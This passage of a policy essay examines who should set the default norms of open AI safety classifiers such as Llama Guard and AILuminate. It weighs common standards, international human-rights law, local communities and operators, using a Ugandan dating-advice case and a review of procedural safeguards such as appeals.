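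ROOST and Musubi published a guide for operators, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, in October 2026. According to Ponak and colleagues' summary, operators should ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. The guide also explains when to send messages from a small model to a larger one and how to set the thresholds. ROOST then held a workshop where operators could run one of their own policies through several models and compare the verdicts. This comparison is probably the most useful help for a small platform, because it shows where the models disagree before users find out.

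Screening messages with a small model before sending some to a larger one saves money, but it can reintroduce the small model's default norms. If a platform uses Llama Guard for the first check and sends only flagged messages to gpt-oss-safeguard, which has the platform's own policy, the second model can clear harmless messages that Llama Guard flagged. But it never receives local insults that Llama Guard didn't flag, so those get through under Meta's norms without being checked against the platform's policy. A platform can reduce this problem by setting a very low flagging threshold for the first check or by sending a random sample of unflagged messages to the second model.

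There is little public evidence on how often operators change the defaults. Zentropi says some of the world's largest websites use its CoPE models, so some operators evidently write their own policies. The company doesn't name these websites or say how many there are, and Ponak and colleagues give no figures either.

Operators may not know which classifiers they can customise, since specialists disagree. *Shieldstral* classes ShieldGemma as adaptable and Llama Guard 4 as fixed, while *CoPE* describes ShieldGemma's policies as predefined and Llama Guard 4 as adaptable through its prompt. Even a classifier made for custom policies may use another organisation's policy by default. The one-billion-parameter version of PolicyLM has a custom mode, but Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* lists NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 categories as the default.

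## Who should set the norms of a shared classifier

Operators can rewrite a classifier's policy, but someone has to write the default, and a small platform may never change it. Standards bodies want a common minimum for every region. Many human-rights lawyers would start from international treaties. Others would leave the decision to the communities or legal systems where users live, and still others to the operator that runs the model. The four camps mostly agree about threats and child abuse and disagree most about religion, sex and politics.

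### A common minimum for every region

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate as a common language for industry, academia and regulators, with a list simple enough for wide adoption. The best argument for it is that it is practical, since small platforms get a ready-made list and a regulator can hold two chatbots to the same test. A company that follows a published international list can also cite that list when a government asks it to block more.

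The most serious objection is that operators may mistake the authors' own norms for neutral ones. AILuminate lets a character in a story say things, including hateful ones, that the chatbot could not say in its own voice. Many novelists would defend that rule, but people have long disagreed about what fiction should be allowed to say. India restricted imports of Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* in 1988, and several other countries banned it. An operator who adopts the standard as a neutral minimum may not realize that doing so means taking a side in that dispute.

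Wisniak (2025) makes a broader version of this objection in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Wisniak writes that most people who probe language models for unsafe answers are technical experts from well-off backgrounds who bring "Silicon Valley values" to the work, but cites no survey to support this. The report also says that the workers who label training data come mostly from poorer countries and earn low wages. Probing and labelling are different jobs, so both descriptions could be true. If they are, hiring labellers abroad doesn't do much to change a model's norms, because those workers apply rules that somebody else wrote.

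Defenders of a common minimum have two good replies. They can shorten the list to hazards that nearly every country recognizes, such as child sexual abuse, credible threats and incitement to violence, though that would lose much of AILuminate's coverage, including privacy and defamation. They can also point out that leaving a hazard off the list is a choice about norms too, so no list is neutral. This reply works only if the list's authors say whose norms they used. Ghosh and colleagues say so in their paper, but an operator who downloads a classifier may never read it.

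### The tests in human-rights law

The main treaty on free expression is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 170 states had ratified by 2018. David Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on free expression, argued in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that companies should base their content rules on it. He was writing about social media, but Article 19 of the treaty also protects the right to "seek" and "receive" information. A classifier that blocks a chatbot's answer therefore affects the user's right to receive information, whether or not the chatbot has a right to speak.

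Article 19 allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction passes these tests:

- Legality: the state must adopt the rule through a regular public process and make it precise enough for people to tell what it forbids. A secret rule fails.
- Legitimate aim: the rule must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. A rule about morals should not come from a single tradition.
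- Necessity: the state must demonstrate that the restriction protects that aim, or is likely to.
- Proportionality: the restriction must be the least burdensome one that would work.

Article 20 goes further and requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". An insult alone does not meet that definition. A ban under Article 20 must also pass the Article 19 tests.

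NVIDIA's undefined "Immoral/Unethical" category would fail the test of legality if a state enacted it as law, because nobody could predict what it forbids. Qwen3Guard's political category is more precise, but its published definition gives users little protection if the model also flags messages outside it.

Proportionate enforcement depends mostly on the operator, who decides whether an "unsafe" label leads to a warning or a block. The classifier's score doesn't help much with this choice, because a clear breach of the policy can still be trivial.

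### How far the tests decide a borderline message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a poem that mocks the followers of a religion as gullible. The poem does not call for hostility or violence, so Article 20 does not require a ban. A state might argue under Article 19 that it needs to restrict the poem to protect public order. That argument could be reasonable in a town where similar verses set off a riot last week, but it would be weak almost anywhere else. The classifier receives the same text in both places and usually has no information about the riot.

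Human-rights law limits both how permissive and how restrictive a state can be. A state must prohibit a call to attack the believers, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, considers blasphemy laws incompatible with it unless they target the kind of incitement described in Article 20. Between these limits, two careful lawyers could reach different conclusions about the poem.

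*The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (douek, 2021) mainly argues that international human rights law gives platforms limited guidance. Facebook shouldn't need a treaty to know that inciting genocide is wrong, and in harder cases several answers are compatible with human rights. States also disagree about the law itself; the United States, for example, does not fully accept Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

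Regional human-rights systems differ even on filtering. As Douek explains, the EU's highest court has held that automatic filters can be lawful and sometimes compulsory, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint. A safety classifier that checks a post before anyone else can read it comes close to the practice they disagree about. Kaye thinks states should not require such filtering, because it is likely to amount to censorship before publication.

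Despite these criticisms, douek accepts that human-rights law gives companies and their critics a shared vocabulary and may help a company resist a government's demands. Kaye also values it for making decision-makers explain themselves. A classifier can't apply the tests of necessity and proportionality to each message in a fraction of a second, but its developer could apply them once to each category while writing the policy, and publish the reasoning. That seems the most practical use of Article 19 here.

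### Why the Covenant binds states more directly

Only states ratify the Covenant and owe duties under it. Companies' responsibilities come mainly from the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011 and which are not binding. Under the principles, companies should avoid causing harm, assess their effects on human rights, consult the people affected, and remedy any harm they cause.

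The tests also need adjusting before a company can use them. Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, notes that profit is not among the aims that can justify a restriction under the Covenant. Wisniak points out that companies may also set stricter rules than a state could. For instance, a tutoring service can reasonably forbid swearing, while a government could not forbid it among adults everywhere.

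Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, describes human-rights law as now relevant to relations between individuals and businesses, as well as those between individuals and states. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *UN Expert Group issues report clarifying application of Guiding Principles* (2025), extended the discussion to businesses that deploy AI they did not develop, which would include a shop running Llama Guard on its chatbot.

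The Covenant binds a state directly when the state runs a classifier itself. If a ministry installs one on a chatbot about welfare benefits, each wrongful block is a restriction by the state. A 2026 report from the UN human rights office covers states' duties when they buy or operate AI, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE.

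In June 2026 Kaye's successor, Irene Khan, warned that a few digital platforms and AI companies control too much information. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, she kept the older tests that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Her warning makes shared classifiers look more important, but the tests still don't settle the case of the poem.

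### Local communities and repressive governments

People who live in a place know things that a classifier's developers can't learn from a treaty or a standards body. Kaye suggests, for example, that companies could improve their rules on nudity by consulting indigenous groups in different regions about their customs and art. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with health tests in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. A test translated from English may leave out the questions that Indians ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries.

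There is also a democratic argument. Douek cites Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, who saw "very little to say in favor of a single global rule for Internet speech". They thought even democracies differ on speech because their peoples have different histories and tastes. On this view, Germans are entitled to ban Holocaust denial and Americans to allow it, and a classifier that imposes either rule on both countries overrides a legitimate decision.

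But a government may set the local rule to protect itself. Thailand punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison for each offence. Pakistan has a death penalty for some forms of blasphemy, and dozens of countries criminalize same-sex relations. Kaye found that governments often use vague laws on blasphemy, extremism or "false news" as pretexts for suppressing legitimate speech. A classifier that enforced such laws would apply them to far more speech than any police force could.

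A government can also influence a classifier without writing its policy. In 2017, Kenyan election guidelines gave platforms 24 hours to take down accounts spreading "undesirable political contents". An operator that expects to be penalized for each missed message but not for wrongful blocks has good reason to lower its classifier's blocking threshold.

Supporters of local norms can reply that a community's norms may differ from its government's. The experts who worked with Tattle treated marital rape as a crime even though Indian law did not. But this raises the question of who speaks for the community. Tattle looked for people who belonged to marginalized groups or worked with them, and a panel chosen to match average opinion in India might have disagreed with Tattle's experts about caste or homosexuality. In a country where most people support a blasphemy law, asking the community could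 produce the same rule as asking the government.

A better reply is to shape the policy with local knowledge and limit it with human-rights law. A local panel could add an insult that outsiders would miss, but it could not add a ban on criticizing the king. When a government demands such a ban, Kaye advises companies to insist on a written request with a valid legal basis, interpret it narrowly and consider challenging it in court. A company with staff in the country may still have to choose between complying and withdrawing.

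Kaye's advice offers less protection once a model has open weights. A developer can keep repressive rules out of the default policy, but a government can download a policy-following classifier and give it a repressive policy. Wisniak recommends that developers publish acceptable-use policies with strong human-rights commitments. Such terms might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a security ministry.

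### The operator and the user

The operator usually knows most about the product, including whether its users are children or nurses, and it answers to them when the filter fails. Kaye accepts that companies may consider the size and purpose of their services when deciding which restrictions are necessary. He also favours tools that let users mute certain content or run private groups with their own rules, partly because such groups give vulnerable people a place to talk.

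An operator's interests can still differ from its users'. It may block discussion of abortion to please advertisers, or allow harassment because angry users stay online longer. Giving individual users control has a different problem, because their choices can harm other people. Someone can reasonably switch off a profanity filter, but shouldn't be able to switch off the rule against publishing a neighbour's bank details. A user in a suicidal crisis may also want to remove a filter they would have kept when calmer.

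### A dating question in Uganda

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 made same-sex acts punishable by life in prison and "promotion" of homosexuality by up to 20 years. Suppose a man in Kampala asks a chatbot how to meet men to date. The chatbot suggests getting to know people online first and meeting in a public place, explains the law, and warns that blackmailers and police informers use dating apps.

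AILuminate would probably pass the reply. The standard allows information about consensual sex and treats every locale alike. But, as with prostitution, it leaves open which acts count as crimes, so an annotator in Kampala might still apply Ugandan law. The chatbot's explanation of the law might also need a disclaimer. So the reply would pass mainly because nobody considered the question when writing the standard.

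Human-rights law is much clearer about this message than about the poem. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy. In 2012 it found that Russia had violated a woman's freedom of expression by fining her for displaying, near a school, posters that called homosexuality normal. Uganda could say that it is protecting public morals, but it would have to base those morals on more than one tradition and show that the restriction did not discriminate.

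Ugandans would give different answers. Ugandan law points towards blocking the reply, and polls suggest that most Ugandans disapprove of homosexuality. A Ugandan gay-rights group would allow the reply, and would know far more than a foreign developer about how local blackmailers operate.

An operator's answer would depend on its situation. A health charity based abroad could allow the reply. A telephone company in Kampala might block it because its licence and its employees' freedom are at risk. The user would presumably allow it if he had the choice.

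The table adds a second request, in which somebody asks for help luring gay men on a dating app and blackmailing them.

| Who sets the norm | Advice on dating safely | Help with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body (AILuminate) | Probably safe | Unsafe |
| Human-rights law | Safe | Unsafe |
| Ugandan law | Probably unsafe | Unsafe |
| Ugandan gay-rights group | Safe | Unsafe |
| Operator | Depends on its purpose and legal risk | Unsafe for almost any operator |

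All five rows match on blackmail, which is a crime in Uganda as it is elsewhere. A shared classifier could block it everywhere even if the disagreement about dating remains unresolved.

The label can harm the man even if the operator shows him the answer. If the classifier marks his question as criminal and the operator logs flagged messages, the log becomes a list of people the police might want to find. The operator should therefore worry about what it stores as well as what it blocks. AILuminate's standard covers the content of replies and does not address what operators store.

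### Making a shared policy legitimate

People can accept a rule they dislike if they had a say in it and can challenge it. The legal scholar Barrie Sander therefore separates the content of platform rules from the process, meaning transparency and oversight. The distinction is useful because people can improve the process even while they disagree about what the rules on blasphemy should say.

Kaye asks for public comment on draft rules, consultation with the people affected, and published decisions that work like case law. He also suggests an independent "social media council", similar to a press council, that would hear complaints about several companies. In 2026, developers and standards bodies offer only parts of this for classifiers.

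| Procedure | Closest current practice | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Anyone can join MLCommons' working group | A comment period for people outside the group |
| Published policies | Meta and MLCommons publish definitions of their categories | Borderline examples, with reasons for each verdict |
| Version notes | Meta and MLCommons number their releases | A plain account of which norms changed and why |
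| Paid local expertise | Tattle's workshops and some of the Pluralis raters | Paid influence over the whole hazard list |
| Appeal | Apparently none at the developer level | Somebody who must answer complaints |

MLCommons has published about 1,200 of AILuminate's practice prompts, a tenth of the set. This is the closest it comes to case law, but the prompts show only what the benchmark tests, without the reasons a particular answer passes or fails. Publishing even 50 difficult replies, each with a paragraph on why it passed or failed, would help an operator in Nairobi or Jakarta decide whether it shares MLCommons' view.

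Tattle paid the experts on its project a fee for each workshop. It also set aside money for their psychological support because the discussions dealt with rape and abuse. Such arrangements seem to be unusual. According to Bhatia and colleagues, technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought.

Appeals are the largest gap. Wisniak notes that when a platform uses somebody else's model, responsibility is split and users have little recourse. The operator can reverse a block but may not know why it happened. The developer could correct the problem, but with open weights it doesn't know who is running the model. An individual appeal also does little for someone who needed a chatbot's answer immediately. Operators could probably help more by collecting records of wrongful blocks, removing personal details, and sending them to a body that could show developers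 the pattern.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In March 2024 it urged Meta to end its blanket removal of posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The word often means "martyr" but has other meanings. If Llama Guard misclassifies a post containing the same word on another company's platform, the user can't appeal to the board.

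Good procedures can also give a company more credit than it deserves. Douek warns that companies may adopt the language of human rights without changing much. A developer could likewise collect hundreds of public comments and ignore them. A simple safeguard is to publish the main objections and explain which ones changed the policy.

### What the law requires in 2026

No law appears to require the developer of an open safety classifier to invite public comment on its hazard list, pay local experts or hear appeals. The 2026 New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments call for AI developers to test their models in several languages, which could expose some failures. Bhatia and colleagues welcome this but stress that it is not binding.

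The EU's Digital Services Act imposes some of these duties on platforms. A platform that hosts users' posts must describe its moderation tools, including automated ones, in its terms and give reasons when it removes a post. Larger platforms must also let users complain, and may not leave decisions on complaints entirely to automated systems. These rules fit a social network better than a private conversation with a chatbot, since they concern material that users supply. They also exempt most small firms from handling complaints, and small firms have the most to gain from a free classifier.
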